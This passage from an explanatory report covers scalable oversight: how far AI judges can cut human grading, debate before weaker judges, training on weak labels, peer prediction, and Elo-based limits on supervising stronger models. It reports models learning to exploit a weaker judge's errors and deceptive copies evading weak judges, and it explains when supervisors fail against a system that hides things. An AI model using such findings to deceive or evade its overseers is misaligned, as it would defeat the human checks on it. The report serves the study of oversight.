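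Researchers can correct such errors by checking a sample of the judge's marks. Suppose the judge marks 100,000 answers and people recheck 1,000 of them. If the judge's marks on those 1,000 are 4 percentage points too high on average, the researchers subtract 4 points from its average mark for all 100,000. Dorner and colleagues asked how much this can reduce the human work needed, compared with using human marks alone.

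Researchers have proved that using an AI judge can reduce the number of human marks needed by at most half if the judge marks less accurately than the system answers. For example, suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and the judge marks 900 of the answers correctly. Even if the judge catches all 50 mistakes, it must also have rejected 100 correct answers, so two thirds of the answers it rejects are right. Researchers who would otherwise need 1,000 human marks would still need about 700, even if the judge marked a million answers.

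A judge slightly stronger than the system may do no better than a weaker one. In tests on MMLU, GPT-4 saved less than half the human work when it judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. The leading models saved more than half only when they judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. According to the theory, the judge has to make far fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes a tenth as many, researchers might need as little as a twentieth of the usual human grades.

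The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so it doesn't apply to problems like factoring. It also limits only how much human work a judge can save. People who can mark the answers themselves can still measure the system accurately, but more slowly. Measurement is difficult mainly when no person can mark the system's answers.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

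In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems could argue about a question in front of a weaker judge. As in an interactive proof, the judge wouldn't have to find the answer alone. If one debater made a false claim, the other would have a reason to point out the flaw.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments with debate, which gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, since they could then quote the relevant passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

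Carro and colleagues tested human judges on scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three short turns each.

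People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. When a single adviser argued for one of the answers, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some mistakes, but the judges still did only moderately better than chance. In another experiment, groups of people voted, with more confident members' votes counting for more, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

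Debate was less reliable with AI judges than with people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. Discussion among several similar AI judges didn't solve the problem. A judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges that were right had been more confident.

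Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a better predictor of when debate works. A strong model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it says whether the answer is right and why, and a weaker model decides. The problems all had definite answers, so the researchers could check the judges. They compared this with a version that had no critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

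| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
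| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but the critic helped only one of the judges. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic problem in eight and still became a much better judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

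When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. For example, a critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can check that case without being able to write the program. Further rounds of argument did not measurably help, so a single critique would have been enough. The two conditions are still a hypothesis because they are based on only five pairs of models.

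A very weak judge may do better if the two models co-operate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. On average, this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. This is probably because a weak judge can follow an agreed solution more easily than it can choose between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can get useful information from the disagreement.

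### Training a model on a weaker model's labels

A weak judge can also provide labels for training a stronger model. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Collin Burns and others showing that training on a weaker model's labels can bring out a stronger model's abilities, even though those labels contain the weaker model's mistakes. The stronger model has already learned a great deal, and may need the labels mainly to learn what task people want it to do.

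Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 200 wrong at random. A stronger model trained on these labels may still learn to recognise favourable reviews, because no simple rule would reproduce the 200 mistakes. If the weak model instead always labels sarcastic praise as favourable, the stronger model can easily learn that rule too. So the kind of mistake may matter more than the number. Even if the training works, researchers need some reliable labels to confirm it.

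A model can also learn to exploit a weaker judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors. In another experiment, models trained through debate did this less than models trained by a standard method on an AI judge's marks. A judge that grades a system accurately may therefore become less accurate if the system keeps learning from its grades.

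### Scoring answers by what they predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a weak model to assess stronger ones without asking it which answer is right. Several systems answer the same question. The weak model estimates how likely it is that a second system gave the answer it did, first without seeing the first system's answer and then after seeing it. The first system's score is

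log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

If the first answer raises the estimated probability from 10% to 40%, the first system earns 2 points, using base-2 logarithms. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the system loses 1 point. The systems take turns in each role. This method is called peer prediction, and economists developed it to collect honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers.

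A detective questions several witnesses separately about a robbery. She doesn't know what happened, but if one witness mentions a green van, she can expect others who were there to mention it too. An invented story helps her less in predicting what the others will say. She has to see how the accounts are related, but she can do that without having been at the robbery.

Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no system can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. If their beliefs differ, this is still approximately true when there are enough systems and enough weak models.

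To test peer prediction, researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the systems were more than 100 times larger than the model assessing them. In a separate test, a model with 7 billion parameters gave higher average scores to larger versions of Llama 3.1, the largest of which had 405 billion.

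The scores were good enough to use in training. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a model with only 135 million. This restored most of the accuracy the larger model had lost, and worked better than retraining it on scores from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

This is some of the strongest experimental evidence against the assessor claim, but size is only a rough guide to ability, and the systems lied because the researchers told them to. The theorem applies only to a system that lies alone, so it doesn't cover a group that agrees on a lie. The method might also undervalue a system far ahead of the rest. If the others all repeat a popular misconception, a system that knows better may be less useful for helping the weak model predict their answers than a system that shares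 their mistake.

### Tasks where the gap matters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured the effect of the ability gap between judge and system by treating supervision as a game and giving models Elo ratings for it. In this framework, a model's rating in a game rises with its general ability only within a certain range, because models below the range can't do the job at all and models above it already do it about as well as they can. A large difference in general ability may therefore matter a lot in one game and hardly at all in another.

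Engels then calculated how often a weaker model could successfully supervise one 400 points above it, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players should score about 10 points in 11 games. The calculation allows for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. The success rate was about 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia (a party game in which some players hide which side they are on), 10% for a game about hidden flaws in computer code, and 9% for a war game. All four rates fell as the supervised model became stronger.

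The gap in ability appears to matter most when a system is hiding something and the judge has no independent way to check. Ministral was in this position when Gemini imitated it, as were the ordinary AI judges that faced much larger deceivers. GPT-4o had a similar problem with finance questions it couldn't answer, though nobody was trying to deceive it.

The gap mattered much less when the judge had something specific to check. When GPT-4o was given a correct solution, it graded answers to the questions it had got wrong almost as well as answers to the others. Gemini 3 Flash could use a critic's objections on logic problems it would nearly always have failed. Both code tasks involve finding mistakes, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiments a critic could show the judge an input on which the program failed, whereas in Engels's game the judge had to find a flaw that the stronger model was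 trying to hide.
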